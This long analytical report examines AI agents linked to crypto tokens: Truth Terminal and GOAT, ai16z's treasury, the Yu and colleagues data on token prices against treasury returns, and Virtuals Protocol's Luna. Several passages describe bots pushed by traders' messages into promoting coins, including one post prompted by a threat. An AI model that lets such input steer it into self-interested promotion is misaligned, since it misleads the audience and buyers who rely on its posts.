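DL News reported that Ayrey monitored the account in case he had to stop it from posting something racist, and that he said he had deleted only two posts, both of which showed the original goatse picture. That count excludes drafts he never chose, and he told Pirate Wires that there is material he doesn't let the bot post. He may also have made an early exception to the rule that the bot writes everything. According to MDZ's *Un meme, una inteligencia artificial millonaria y la nueva religión de internet*, the model made up a bitcoin address when Andreessen asked where to send the money, and Ayrey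 created a real wallet and corrected the post. DL News confirms at least that he created the wallet.

None of this is evidence that Ayrey picked posts to raise GOAT's price. He hasn't published the rejected drafts, and it isn't clear that he chose every post by hand. *Terminal Of Truths* (2024), by the blockchain data firm Arkham, describes a "semi-autonomous" agent running in a continuous loop. But by his own account, there was a way for the price to influence the posts through him, which is only a possibility for many agents.

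### Who held the tokens

Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal's largest holding* noted in late October 2024 that Truth Terminal couldn't sign transactions, so it couldn't spend anything. Another X user had prompted it to set up a Solana wallet, Arkham reported, and people sent tokens to the address, but Ayrey controlled the wallet. He said he would transfer the wallet to a trust or similar body and leave its holdings alone until there was a transparent way to govern them.

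By 15 October the wallet held coins worth $656,000, including 1.93 million GOAT worth about $635,000. Its value passed $1 million as GOAT's market capitalisation crossed $400 million, according to CoinGape.

Ayrey disclosed on 21 October that he personally held 1.25 million GOAT tokens, then worth $490,000. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder* reports that, in the same statement, he said other people had given him the tokens, he had passed some on to friends and AI researchers, and he had made no trades since the excitement began because he knew too much about how the bot worked. He had said earlier that he kept his stake low to avoid being "memetically captured".

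GOAT's price and market capitalisation imply a supply of roughly a billion tokens, so the bot's wallet held about 0.2% of the coin and Ayrey a little over 0.1%. Each $100 million added to the market capitalisation raised the paper value of the wallet's holding by around $193,000 and Ayrey's by around $125,000. That is a lot of money to someone choosing between drafts, but far less than the people pestering the bot could have made by buying early and selling. Unlike them, Ayrey had publicly promised not to trade.

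The disclosure came eleven days after launch, during a crash in GOAT's price. On 20 October the bot had misspelled "groups" in a post, and traders decided a human must have written it. GOAT fell by nearly 60% before partly recovering. Ayrey explained that the model's spelling gets worse the longer it reads X, because it starts to imitate the posts.

The typo mattered because buyers evidently wanted more than good jokes and were paying for the belief that no human was writing them. Operators therefore gain by appearing to do very little, which is a reason for caution about any operator's claim of non-interference, including Ayrey's. But Ayrey told Agnew about selecting branches, which he would be unlikely to volunteer if preserving the illusion were all that mattered to him.

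### Gifts as payment for attention

Other promoters noticed what the bot's endorsement had done for GOAT. Within two weeks of GOAT's launch, the bot's wallet held more than 300 different tokens, most of them with no real value. Blockworks compared the wallet to a billboard. Anyone can inspect it, so people checking what the bot owns see the coins that appear there.

The sender gives up very little. Someone who has created a coin for a couple of dollars can give away part of the supply and keep the rest. The gift is worth something only if attention raises the price, which also makes the sender's remaining tokens more valuable. It works like a sales commission, except that the recipient never agreed to sell anything and can't stop the gifts.

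The largest early gift came from fans who found a passage in the old Claude conversations describing a coin called SCOOP, whose imaginary founder wanted half of the supply. Someone launched SCOOP and sent the bot that share. On paper, the gift was worth over $7 million one morning and $4.4 million later the same day. Fartcoin, another token that grew out of the bot's posts, did far better and reached a market capitalisation of $2.4 billion in January 2025, according to Pirate Wires.

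The gifts themselves may not have influenced the model, since a deposit in a wallet doesn't change the prompt unless someone adds it. Traders mostly tried to influence the bot by writing to it, which was free. Pirate Wires reports that the bot once posted about a token because an account had threatened to throw it into a bathtub with a microwave.

### Did the bot drift?

The bot's subject matter changed little after GOAT's launch. Its Goatse jokes, requests for money and idea of a token all date from the summer of 2024. After the launch it posted that it wanted to raise enough to buy its own data centre and plant forests, but according to MDZ it had wished for its own servers and a "laboratory of existential hope" in a forest before Andreessen's grant. Someone who first looked at the account in November might well have missed this history and concluded that money had turned the bot from poetry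 to salesmanship.

Truth Terminal did bring up coins more often. Soon after the launch, when GOAT had never been worth more than $19 million, Ayrey wrote that "100% of all of its probability branches right now are coin shilling", shilling being slang for paid or self-interested promotion. He may have been exaggerating, but if this was literally true, every draft he could choose from was an advertisement, and even an operator who wanted to publish poetry would have had none. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this sort of crowding out when two tasks draw on the same limited effort, though here the limited resource was Truth Terminal's prompt.

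Ayrey added that he would have to rethink how the bot handled mentions, the posts in which other users address it. If the model's spelling deteriorated because it imitated what it read on X, a prompt full of traders praising coins would make it praise coins for the same reason. GOAT's price could therefore influence the bot even if the model had no price data, because the price affected what traders wrote to the bot and the bot imitated their posts.

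A rough test of this explanation is possible, because if the traders' messages caused the promotion, screening them out should reduce it even while there is still money to be made. Ayrey later built a filter that reduced the bot's dealings with crypto accounts. By the time of the 2025 profile, the bot was chatting in a forum run by his research lab, Upward Spiral, with people who study AI consciousness and child development, and with people who just wanted to talk about goatse. It had repeatedly offered to give Ayrey all its memecoin money. This fits the explanation, but the filter could also have hidden a tendency that was still there, and the forum has a different audience and different prompts.

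A weekly count of the bot's posts by subject from June 2024 would be much better evidence than the striking posts that journalists and scholars quote, which are a biased sample. Index.vn, for example, describes a quick shift from philosophical and provocative messages to the crypto markets. It could be right about the proportions, but a few quotations can't establish that, particularly when the bot had pitched a token within weeks of going online.

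### A captured agent or a show with a price attached

Ayrey has described the bot as shaped by reward. In a post reproduced in IQ.wiki's *Andy Ayrey*, he wrote that "audience reinforcement and hive intelligence puts evolutionary pressure on the character". During the typo crash he also mentioned audience capture, the process by which performers become what their followers want. The episode is consistent with this account: the bot's holding was public, its audience got richer when it mentioned the coin, and it mentioned the coin many times in a short period.

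The case for token price as a reward signal is weakest on reinforcement in the technical sense, where past rewards change future behaviour. Pirate Wires and Agnew both describe how Ayrey trained the model before it went on X, but neither mentions any later training on price or engagement. Without such training, or some memory of which posts had been rewarded, the model would have responded only to its input that day. Ayrey, however, could learn from experience what the audience liked.

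The alternative is that the bot kept up an act it already had and traders attached money to it. Seth Lazar, a philosopher writing in Tech Policy Press, stresses the human role in the bot's rise. A person created GOAT, and Ayrey acted as the bot's agent, consulting it and then carrying out its wishes. Lazar adds that Ayrey had signalled in August that he intended to do something like this, so the coin was less surprising than it seemed in October, although Ayrey denied any part in launching it. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* calls the episode an illustration of hyperstition, a fiction that comes true because people act on it.

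This second account better explains how the affair began. A stranger made the coin, traders had pushed it to $1.8 million before the bot joined in, and the jokes were already months old. It explains the flood of promotional drafts less well, since the bot's output did change once there was money to be made from it. Most plausibly, the money led people to write to the bot, and their messages filled its prompt for a while.

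Whether this counts as drift also depends on whose mission is meant. A feed full of coin adverts is a clear departure from poetry and fart jokes, but Ayrey was interested in how ideas spread. In a comment quoted in Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?*, he said the coin was interesting because it "creates an extra incentive to spread a meme far and wide". In an experiment on how ideas spread, hype is close to being the result, and a rising price is a reasonable sign of success. Even so, he resisted some of the hype. He wrote that there was a strong pull toward letting the bot trade and playing up the story of crypto AI agents, which he considered the least interesting part of the project.

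### From Ayrey's wallet to a foundation

In November 2024 Ayrey moved the bot's funds to a multisig wallet, where several key holders must approve any withdrawal. CoinGape's *GOAT Price At Risk?* quotes his promise of no trades until he had published a clear statement on how the wallet would be governed.

The following January, Ayrey announced a foundation to hold the wallets and the intellectual property. According to Pandey (2025), in *Truth Terminal Foundation Brings Independent AI to Crypto*, he had concluded that he was legally responsible for all of it, and the foundation could hire staff and buy computer hardware on the bot's behalf. In a statement carried by Coinlive, Ayrey described the arrangement as a short-term guardianship, with the aim of eventually making Truth Terminal a "sovereign, independent entity". GOAT rose 31% in a day around that time.

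On 21 January 2025 the treasury sold some of its Fartcoin and spent the proceeds on GOAT, CoinGape reported. People suspected the bot of pushing up GOAT's price with its posts, and the humans in charge of the wallet had now done so directly by buying it. Their motive may have been innocent, because GOAT was the coin most closely tied to the project and Ayrey said at the same time that he meant to give away his own GOAT when circumstances allowed.

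By 2026, Truth Terminal apparently still lacked the legal independence that Ayrey wanted. It can't own or spend money in its own name, but its human custodians can, and they are still the people to ask about what its wallet buys. The foundation exists so that humans can spend on the bot's behalf, and the treasury has already made trades. MDZ's article, online in June 2026, therefore overstates the difficulty when it says that the AI has earned $66 million and can't spend a cent of it because the law doesn't recognize such an owner. The same article reports that $1,000 of Andreessen's grant went to Ayrey for access to an image generator.

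## ai16z and ten other agent treasuries: token price against results

ai16z's performance is easier to measure than the quality of Truth Terminal's jokes and poetry. Its makers promised that an AI system would invest a pool of money and eventually outperform one of the world's best-known venture capitalists. A token price that followed the fund's returns would have been a fair reward for that work. But for ai16z and most of the similar funds that researchers have examined, the token price had little visible connection to returns.

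### A $1 million fund with a $97 million token

Shaw Walters, a developer known as Shaw, launched ai16z on 24 October 2024 through Daos.fun, a site where people could sell tokens, invest the proceeds for a fixed period and then let holders exchange their tokens for the fund's assets. ai16z was to run for a year. Its name played on a16z, Marc Andreessen's firm, and its AI manager was called "Marc AIndreessen", or AI Marc. Shaw wrote that he was trying to beat Andreessen at what he does best, not parody him, according to The Block's *Marc Andreessen shoutouts help AI-powered VC fund ai16z to nearly $100 million* (2024).

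The fund had about $1 million in assets, mostly degenai, the token of another AI character that Shaw had made. After Andreessen mentioned the project in two posts on X, the market capitalisation of ai16z briefly reached $96.6 million, then fell back to about $50 million by the afternoon of 27 October. At those prices, buyers paid about $97 and then about $50 for each dollar of the fund's assets. The fund was three days old and had almost no trading record, so its trading results can't explain these swings. Anyone who bought at the top and meant to hold until the fund closed needed its assets to grow almost a hundredfold to break even.

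AI Marc was supposed to trade on tips from token holders. The software would track how much money the fund would have made by following each person's advice, and give more weight to people with good records and large holdings. But a tip counts as good if the coin's price rises, and in a thin liquidity pool the person who gave the tip can raise the price with a small purchase. SolanaFloor's *From Memecoins to Meme Hedge Funds* pointed out a more direct approach, buying ai16z solely to persuade AI Marc to invest the treasury in coins the buyer already owned. The degenai bot evidently wasn't promoting everything its maker sold. According to the same article, it posted that ai16z had already peaked and would never reach $100 million, which was badly wrong.

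Donated tokens also funded development, and their value depended on the token's price, whatever the fund earned. In its recap of 1 November, ElizaOS (2024) reported that Elijah, an investor who held 16% of ai16z, had donated most of his stake to developers and creators and kept about 5%. At a market capitalisation of $50 million, the donated 11% was worth $5.5 million on paper, over five times as much as the fund. The recap also mentions an 8% "carry", normally the share of profits that a fund's managers keep, which would go toward buying degenai. Since degenai was the fund's main holding, spending profits on it would have made the fund look even more successful.

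### How prices get into the prompt

Shaw's team built AI Marc on their own framework, Eliza, which later became ElizaOS. The whole ai16z project took that name in January 2025 after Andreessen's firm objected to the old one. In *Eliza*, Gao, Walters and colleagues (2025) stress that the framework is an ordinary program that its user fully controls. The user writes a character file that sets the agent's personality and background, and chooses which actions the model may take, such as placing buy and sell orders.

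The Providers described earlier can put market data in the model's prompt. Early documentation from ai16z describes a token provider that fetches a token's price, recent price change and 24-hour trading volume. A wallet provider lists each holding with its balance and dollar value. By default the framework stores such data for five minutes, so the prices in the prompt may be slightly old.

An agent built on ElizaOS has price data, wallet balances and the ability to trade only if its developers add optional plugins. The built-in components listed in ElizaOS's *Providers* supply other information, such as the time, recent messages and the character description. Yu and colleagues counted more than 90 plugins in the framework's registry.

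ai16z's treasury was unusual in one respect that matters here, because ai16z itself was among its three largest holdings. A wallet provider connected to that treasury would have put the price of the agent's own token in the prompt as one line in a routine list. If the prompt also told the model to increase the value of the portfolio, promoting ai16z would have been one way to do it, even if nobody had thought of the token as a target. Nobody outside the project can tell whether this happened, since the settings of deployed agents aren't public.

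### What Yu and colleagues measured

*Paper Agents, Paper Gains* provides the best evidence on whether agent token prices followed results. Yu and colleagues collected about 1,900 AI-tagged projects with a recorded market value from CoinGecko, and 182 projects with venture funding from the Messari database. They found 1,035 that offered investment services in decentralised finance (DeFi), which means trading and lending through programs on a blockchain. They surveyed ten prominent ones, chosen to vary in strategy and openness, and don't claim the ten are representative.

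The measurements required agents with a public treasury address and a traded token. The comparison of token value with treasury value covers ten agents, seven built on ElizaOS and three on Virtuals. The profit figures cover 11 treasuries on Solana, those of the same seven ElizaOS agents plus Truth Terminal, Zerebro, Lola and Nuclease DAO. (A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a group whose token holders vote on how to use shared funds.) The profit figures exclude the Virtuals agents because buyers on Virtuals must first acquire a shared currency, which makes it hard to tell which agent they were investing in.

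To estimate profits, Yu and colleagues looked at each wallet's balance at the end of each day. If the balance had gone up, they counted the increase as a purchase at that day's median price, and if it had gone down, they counted a sale. They assumed that the tokens bought first were also sold first. Total profit is then the profit already made on sales, *R*, plus the gain or loss on the tokens that remain:

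$$\text{profit} = R + (q \times p - \text{cost of the remaining tokens})$$

Here *q* is the number of tokens left and *p* is the current price. Suppose someone buys 100 tokens at $1 and another 100 at $3, then sells 150 at $2. The first 100 made $100 and the next 50 lost $50, so *R* is $50. If the price later falls to $0.50, the remaining 50 tokens are worth $25 but cost $150, a loss of $125, so the holder has lost $75 overall.

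Daily balances don't show why tokens moved, so the method counts gifts and transfers as trades. A founder who received a million tokens for nothing appears to have bought them at the market price, which hides most of the profit from selling them. When someone moves tokens to an exchange, they appear to have sold them to the exchange's wallet. If the price then collapses, that wallet shows a large loss that belongs to the exchange's customers, or perhaps to nobody if they had already sold to each other.

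### Token value and treasury value

A fund's token ought to be worth roughly what the fund owns, plus something for the profits that buyers expect. Dividing the peak market capitalisations in *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* by the peak treasury values gives these ratios:

| Agent | Peak market capitalisation | Peak treasury value | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axelrod | $22.7 million | $2,244 | 10,100 |
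| Vader AI | $142.6 million | $27,470 | 5,200 |
| Aiccelerate DAO | $275.0 million | $171,956 | 1,600 |
| ICM | $28.4 million | $152,874 | 186 |
| ai16z | $2,717 million | $22.96 million | 118 |
| Big PharmAI | $57.9 million | $694,838 | 83 |
| Ribbita | $428,160 | $25,317 | 17 |
| bAInance Labs | $7.8 million | $691,561 | 11 |
| TOPKEK | $2.3 million | $1.45 million | 1.6 |
| kotopia | $1.11 million | $1.07 million | 1.0 |

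Yu and colleagues compare these with large DeFi services such as Aave and Uniswap, whose ratios are below 1. That comparison is a little unfair, because most of those services' assets are customers' deposits. Listed companies that exist to hold cryptocurrency are a better match, and they trade at one to three times the value of their holdings. Among the agent treasuries, only TOPKEK and kotopia were in that range.

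The token and the treasury usually peaked on different days. When the token peaked, the treasury was at or below its maximum, so the ratio that day was at least as high as the one in the table. This may explain why Yu and colleagues write that Vader AI's ratio exceeded 10,000, when their own figures give about 5,200. They may have used a daily ratio, though they don't say so. They also describe ai16z's peak treasury as 20 times the next largest, when it was about 16 times.

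Even the treasury values are an imperfect measure of results. Big PharmAI and ICM, like ai16z, held their own tokens among their top three assets. Aiccelerate DAO held bAInance, and bAInance Labs held kotopia. Rising demand for agent tokens would therefore have raised the value of several treasuries even if they had made no good trades. Each of the ten treasuries' main holdings also included at least one token with a market capitalisation below $10 million, and such tokens are hard to sell at the quoted price.

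Seven of the ten tokens peaked between 26 December 2024 and 14 January 2025, and nearly all the treasuries peaked later. If buyers had been responding to investment results, the treasuries should have done well first, or at about the same time. Buyers might have foreseen the treasuries' gains, but seven funds are unlikely to have earned their reputations in the same three weeks. The exact delays are less certain. Yu and colleagues date ai16z's peak to 9 January, while a later lawsuit against its makers dates it to 2 January, and a week matters because some of the delays were only a few days.

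### Who made money

By the end of February 2026, the 11 treasuries had a combined gain of $34.3 million, and the 925,323 wallets that had held their tokens had a combined loss of $191.7 million. The totals in this table come from multiplying the average result by the number of wallets:

| Project | Wallets | Total for holders | Median wallet | Wallets in profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ai16z | 323,320 | −$4.5 million | −$3.93 | 26.1% |
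| Truth Terminal (GOAT) | 287,946 | +$24.1 million | −$0.01 | 35.8% |
| Zerebro | 222,433 | +$8.4 million | −$0.19 | 23.7% |
| Big PharmAI | 27,104 | −$23.7 million | −$1.85 | 26.7% |
| Lola | 21,038 | −$3.0 million | $0.00 | 25.9% |
| ICM | 20,745 | −$15.0 million | −$21.05 | 15.2% |
| Aiccelerate DAO | 9,982 | −$165.8 million | −$29.69 | 6.2% |
| bAInance Labs | 6,920 | −$8.1 million | −$0.24 | 9.5% |
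| kotopia | 3,344 | −$0.1 million | $0.00 | 27.5% |
| TOPKEK | 2,051 | −$0.1 million | −$0.10 | 26.1% |
| Nuclease DAO | 440 | −$4.0 million | −$10.07 | 4.3% |

Aiccelerate DAO, with about 1% of the wallets, accounts for 87% of the holders' combined loss, and a single wallet there lost $56.7 million. Across the other ten projects, the net loss was about $26 million, or $28 per wallet. The combined loss therefore doesn't show that holders generally got poor while the funds got rich.

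The amount of money that moved between holders was much larger than the net figure. The top 1% of profitable wallets (2,590 wallets) made $1.81 billion, an average of about $700,000 each. That was 81.4% of all gains, so total gains were about $2.2 billion and total losses were about $2.4 billion. These wallets are closer to the top 0.3% of all wallets, not the top 1% as stated in the paper's abstract.

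The typical wallet lost very little. Yu and colleagues state in their abstract that median returns were negative on every platform, but their results show medians of exactly zero for Lola and kotopia and a loss of one cent for Truth Terminal. Overall, 62.2% of wallets lost money. Most of these losses were small, but a few were very large, including $96.8 million for one GOAT wallet. That wallet may belong to an exchange or a liquidity pool, in which case the figure reflects how the method handles transfers rather than one person's trading losses.

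Holders' gains at the height of the boom are similarly unclear. Yu and colleagues give the peak as $2.4 billion in some places and $3.85 billion in another. They put ai16z's peak alone at $2.45 billion, so perhaps the smaller figure covers only ai16z.

The tokens had fallen by an average of 93% from their peaks, while SOL's worst fall during the study period was 54%. These figures compare holding the tokens with holding SOL, but they don't measure how well the treasuries invested. That would require comparing each treasury's return, as a percentage of its capital, with the return from leaving the money in SOL. A gain of $34.3 million isn't enough to make that comparison, particularly for funds that received donations.

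Yu and colleagues call the $34.3 million a paper gain, which normally means that the owner still holds assets that have risen in value. But ai16z, by far the largest fund, had only $138,957 left in its treasury at the end of November 2025. An unrealised gain can't be larger than the value of the assets still held, so unless another treasury held many millions of dollars, most of the gain must count as realised. In this method, that only means that the tokens left the wallet on a day when their price was high. The fund may have sold them, or someone may have moved them to another address.

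Results for holders didn't consistently follow results for the treasury. ai16z's treasury made a large profit, while its holders as a group lost slightly. Aiccelerate DAO's treasury also made money, but its holders lost the most of all. Truth Terminal's treasury lost money, but GOAT holders came out ahead. Zerebro was the only one of these four where both did well, but it is weak evidence that a treasury's success carries over to its token. In *Beckwith v. Yu* (2026), a proposed class action, buyer Jonathan Beckwith alleges that Zerebro's founders never built a working autonomous agent, and that they secretly used a network of their own wallets to generate trading volume while selling tokens that had cost them nothing. (The defendant, Jeffy Yu, is not the Jay Yu who co-wrote *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*.) If these allegations are true, some of Zerebro's "holders" were its founders.

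Yu and colleagues note that the distribution of gains resembles that of Ponzi and pyramid schemes. They stress that they aren't accusing anyone, and attribute the losses to an immature market that better standards could improve. Yu and Sui list Pantera Capital, an investment firm, as an affiliation, and Zhao, the third author, lists Ava Labs, a blockchain company. Because the findings are unflattering to the industry, these affiliations are probably more reason to doubt the hopeful interpretation than the numbers.

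### What good trading was worth

Suppose that a treasury earns a return *g*, and that the token's market capitalisation rises by exactly the amount the treasury earned. With a ratio *m* of market capitalisation to treasury value, the token price rises by:

$$\frac{g}{m}$$

Suppose an operator owns $100,000 of the token and the treasury grows by 10% in an excellent month. If the token's total value equals the treasury's, the operator gains $10,000. At ai16z's ratio of 118, the gain is $85, and at Axelrod's it is about $1. In the earlier example based on Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, one hour of promotion was worth $800 to an operator with the same holding. The operator would need another reason, such as pride or a performance fee, to spend much time on investing.

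The ratio alone doesn't prove that good trading went unrewarded, because buyers may respond to more than the money earned. A good month might convince them that the agent has skill, and they might then pay for years of future profits. In Stein's model of share prices, an extra dollar of earnings can raise the shares' value by several dollars for this reason. A high ratio might even reflect high expectations, which bad trading would disappoint.

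Yu and colleagues didn't test whether the tokens of funds that did well in a given month rose more than other agent tokens that month. The shared peak and the inconsistent results for holders suggest that the link between results and token price was weak. When ai16z's price was highest, it had no record of autonomous trading for buyers to reward, but they could see its publicity. Blockworks' *Stanford lab partners with team behind 'ai16z' AI agent project* describes the project funding a university lab while its assets were still only "set to be traded" by AI Marc. Shaw called the funding the funniest thing they could do. It also supported research and may have done some good, but the article's writer thought that projects like this had to "keep the joke going".

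When the price fell, good work apparently didn't help much either. In an August 2026 post reproduced in Cryptoast's *ElizaOS : Le fondateur déclare le token « mort » après un procès* (2026), Walters complained that what his team had built was "completely ignored because number down". He had an obvious interest in blaming the market, but his complaint is what one would expect if the price determined how much attention the work received.

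None of this establishes that ai16z drifted toward hype. Yu and colleagues measured prices and returns, and didn't examine what the agents posted or what anyone was trying to achieve. The team produced software that other developers used widely. They also gave a technical reason for failing to deliver an AI investor, telling Yu and colleagues in an interview that language models "cannot trade well" without human insight. A team that finds its original mission too difficult may turn to something else even if it has no token.

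### Who was doing the trading

ai16z never claimed at launch that AI Marc was already trading by himself, at least in its more careful statements. An FAQ that The Block quoted in October 2024 promised this for "the near future". But the fund's page on Daos.fun described it as "fully managed by Marc AIndreessen", according to Protos' *Marc Andreessen’s crypto-trading AI breakthrough is human-operated*, which reported that humans were making the trades. Protos is less reliable on the money. It reported that the fund's assets had fallen from $96 million to $37 million, when those were market capitalisations and the fund had only about $1 million.

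After the project changed its name in early 2025, its own page, ElizaOS's *Autonomous Investing by AI Agents*, still described the autonomous investor as something the team was working on, though the token had already peaked at $2.7 billion. According to Blockworks' *AI agents are not agentic*, Haseeb Qureshi of the investment firm Dragonfly compared AI agents of the time to the Wizard of Oz because they had no long-term plans and weren't moving money to achieve goals. The team behind Virtuals similarly told Yu and colleagues that most agents on its own platform were basic connections to other software.

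In April 2026 a buyer named Gorka Pikabea sued Walters, Eliza Labs and others. According to ClaimDepot's *They Named It After a Top VC Firm*, he alleged that they had advertised an agent as autonomous when humans controlled it. He also claimed that in November 2024 Walters announced there would be no new coin while preparing one, which then reached a market capitalisation of $80 million within an hour. A year later the project replaced ai16z with a new token and increased the supply from 1.1 billion to 11 billion. Pikabea alleged that existing holders received only 60% of the new tokens, which would have reduced a 1% share of the supply to 0.6%.

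The case ended without a ruling on whether humans had run the fund. Walters called the claim ridiculous but said the project couldn't afford to fight it, and he settled by handing over the remaining treasury. The Block's *Eliza Labs founder declares native token 'dead,' winds down foundation* (2026) reports that he is closing the foundation, will continue with the open-source software, and will never connect Eliza with a token again.

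Yu and colleagues propose several ways to verify an agent's autonomy. An operator could publish signed logs that connect each of the agent's decisions to a trade, or run the agent in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that can prove which program it ran. These measures would rule out the simplest deception, in which a person makes a trade and credits the AI, but they wouldn't show who had influenced the decision. AI Marc was designed to follow tips from humans, so an operator could have sent it a tip, let it act, and truthfully reported that the software had made the trade.

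Openness can also lose money for a fund that really does trade. Anyone who can predict its purchases can front-run them, buying first and selling to the fund at a higher price. Yu and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that funds run by algorithms can't be fully fair to their investors without losing some profit to such traders. An honest operator therefore has a reason to keep the agent's instructions private, and so does one who makes the trades by hand.

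## Virtuals Protocol: agents funded by trading in their own tokens

Virtuals Protocol, where the trading agent Axelrod launched its token, has a written rule that funds an agent by giving the people behind it a share of the fee on trades in its token. The platform runs mainly on Base, a blockchain started by the exchange Coinbase. It has its own currency, VIRTUAL, which most buyers of agent tokens must acquire first.

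*버추얼 프로토콜(VIRTUAL)* (2025), by the South Korean exchange Coinone, summarises the company's case for tokens, which is that investors earn according to how well an agent performs and builders improve the agent as users respond to it. This works only if the token's price follows the agent's performance and the people responding are users, not traders.

### How a launch works

A new agent comes with 1 billion tokens, according to Four Pillars, a crypto research firm. They first trade against VIRTUAL on a bonding curve, and the creator can buy before anyone else. Pear by Virtuals, a third-party guide to the early terms, gives the example of a creator who spent 2,000 VIRTUAL (then about $3,000) and received 24.8% of the supply. The constant-product formula gives the same figure if the curve starts as though it already held 6,000 VIRTUAL and the platform takes a 1% fee, so that 1,980 of the creator's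 2,000 reach the curve:

$$1-\frac{6{,}000}{6{,}000+1{,}980}\approx 0.248$$

The token "graduates" to an ordinary liquidity pool when the curve has collected 42,000 VIRTUAL. A creator who sold the whole stake back to the curve just before then would receive at least 26,000 VIRTUAL for the 2,000 spent, with the difference coming from later buyers. After graduation, the platform locks the pool's reserves for ten years, so the creator can't withdraw them directly but can still sell tokens into the pool.

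Virtuals Protocol has published a template for a successful launch. The creator issues the token, buys the planned share of the supply, tells friends and investors, and announces the launch on X. When the token graduates, the company, its founders and its team also announce the graduation. The template allows ten minutes for this, or up to two hours if the creator also gives tokens away. The agent doesn't have to do anything in that time, so a fast graduation mostly reflects the creator's contacts and publicity.

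Bots known as snipers buy in the first seconds of a launch and resell to slower buyers. For a time, Virtuals made the first purchases itself and set aside tokens worth $12 million to fight the bots, according to Nethermind, a blockchain engineering firm. Later launches used a tax that starts at 99% and falls by one percentage point a minute until only the ordinary 1% fee remains, Blockworks reports. The platform uses this tax to buy the agent's own token, so a rush of early buyers also funds purchases that support the price.

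Another launch option ties funding directly to price. It reserves a quarter of the token supply for fundraising and automatically sells the team's tokens as the project's valuation rises from $2 million to $160 million. The newsletter Bankless describes such funding as "earned, not granted", but the sales are triggered by valuation, which can rise on a rumour. A team that builds something useful gets nothing from them if its project stays below $2 million. Spore.fun's breeding threshold had the same weakness.

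Coinspeaker's *Virtuals Protocol Debuts 60-Day Trial for Founders, VIRTUAL Shows Signs of Life* describes a newer option that gives founders 60 days to decide whether to continue. If they decide not to, the platform closes the pool and refunds eligible holders. This limits the damage from an abandoned project, but the project's capital still comes from trading during the 60 days, so what attracts money doesn't change.

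### A busy day and a quiet day

Creators normally receive 70% of the 1% trading fee and the Virtuals treasury receives 30%, according to Coin Bureau's *Virtuals Protocol Review 2026* (2026). Sources disagree about how the fee is split before a token graduates. The news site Forkast reports the same split from the start, whereas TokenRadar's *Virtuals Protocol (VIRTUAL)* reports that the treasury takes the whole fee until graduation.

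The rules for using trading fees have also changed. Alea Research's *Spotlight* describes an earlier plan to spend nearly 13 million VIRTUAL of accumulated fees on buying agent tokens over 30 days. If that sum was the full 1% fee, it came from trades worth about 1.3 billion VIRTUAL. The purchases would have supported token prices, which helps every holder, whereas most of the fees now go to creators.

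The table applies the current split to a busy day and a quiet day of trading in LUNA, the token of the platform's best-known agent. The busy day's volume comes from CoinMarketCap's *Luna by Virtuals* and the quiet day's from CoinGecko's *Luna by Virtuals*.

| | Busy day | Quiet day |
|---|---|---|
| Value of tokens traded | $1,280,000 | $685 |
| Fee at 1% | $12,800 | $7 |
| Creator's share | $8,960 | $5 |
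| Treasury's share | $3,840 | $2 |

These are upper estimates, since some of the trading may have happened on outside exchanges that don't charge the fee. LUNA's price rose 41% on the busy day, but the creator would have earned just as much if it had fallen on the same volume. The creator earns almost 1,900 times as much on the busy day as on the other, and the calculation doesn't depend on how well Luna performed.

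The split also makes fake trading cheaper for creators than for anyone else. Suppose a creator secretly trades $100,000 worth of the token between two wallets. The fee is $1,000, but the creator gets $700 of it back, so they pay only $300 to make the market look busy.

One advantage of trading fees is that a creator with a steady income from them has less need to sell tokens to cover expenses and a reason to keep the project alive. A founder who has tokens but no fee income may make the most money by selling near the peak and leaving.

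### Luna: an entertainer with a chart on screen

Luna is an animated singer in AI-DOL, a virtual girl group that Virtuals created, and was famous before it had a token. Virtuals Protocol's *Monthly Update* (September 2024) announced that the company was creating "the world’s greatest entertainer". The group already had more than 500,000 followers on TikTok, where about 700 viewers sent gifts during an average livestream. Luna would sing, chat and do 15 squats while meowing. An act that depends on viewers' gifts already has a strong reason to seek attention, so Luna's stunts alone aren't evidence that the token had an effect.

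Luna's makers published plans to expand its fan base through podcasts, games, virtual concerts and merchandise, and the public could watch online as the model reasoned about how to attract more followers. The plans set no target for LUNA's price or market capitalisation. This suggests that attention, but not price, was an explicit objective, although the prompts Luna ran on would be better evidence than a roadmap.

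Luna's makers advertised live commentary on purchases and sales of LUNA, so the model must have received data about them. Buying the token could therefore get a viewer noticed, much as a gift did. Nansen, a blockchain analytics firm, described a round-the-clock livestream with the token chart "front and center".

Virtuals thought this was good for the act. It argued in its September update that "hyperfinancialisation is the key to anchoring attention", meaning that people keep watching something when they have money at stake. If that is right, token trading served Luna's mission, and the case for drift depends on the new audience having wanted something different from the old one.

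In October 2024 Virtuals gave Luna control of a wallet. One campaign sent LUNA to people who put the address of a Base wallet in their X profiles. The recipients then had a reason to want the price to rise, and their profiles advertised the giveaway. Four Pillars reports that the price then rose dramatically and that traders rushed to the platform's other agents. According to CoinGecko, LUNA peaked on 27 October at $0.2518, or about $252 million for the whole supply. But GOAT had approached $880 million three days earlier, and traders were looking for the next AI coin. The giveaway may have directed some of their money to LUNA, but it did not cause the boom.

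Four Pillars attributes the campaign to Luna acting autonomously, but Luna had a sizeable human team. Solana Compass reports that a founder known as whip_queen_ led its creative direction, alongside a co-founder of one of Malaysia's largest TikTok marketing agencies. Paying people to display something in their profiles is a familiar marketing idea, so people may have designed the campaign while the model picked the recipients.

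LUNA's price was a poor measure of how well Luna entertained people. When the price peaked, the system for passing an agent's revenue to its token holders was not yet working, and Four Pillars found that most people were using the platform to speculate on launches. CryptoPotato's *What is Virtuals* notes that holders also sometimes received free tokens from other projects. This gave people a reason to own LUNA even if they had never watched a livestream.

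Luna's audience later grew while the price of its token, LUNA, fell. Luna had more than 950,000 TikTok followers by January 2025 and eventually more than a million. By late June 2026 the token was 98.2% below its peak. Anyone judging Luna by the token would have concluded that it had failed, even though it did well by its makers' own measure.

Luna has gone from singing for teenagers on TikTok to selling advertising to token projects. HOL's *Luna*, a directory entry, describes it as a "campaign orchestrator for crypto token projects" that produces narratives, memes and music videos for other people's tokens. LUNA's price had little value left as a reward in 2026, so it probably wasn't the immediate cause of the change. But the token had brought Luna a crypto audience, and the likely customers on a crypto marketplace are people with tokens to promote.

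### aixbt: commentary that moves what it comments on

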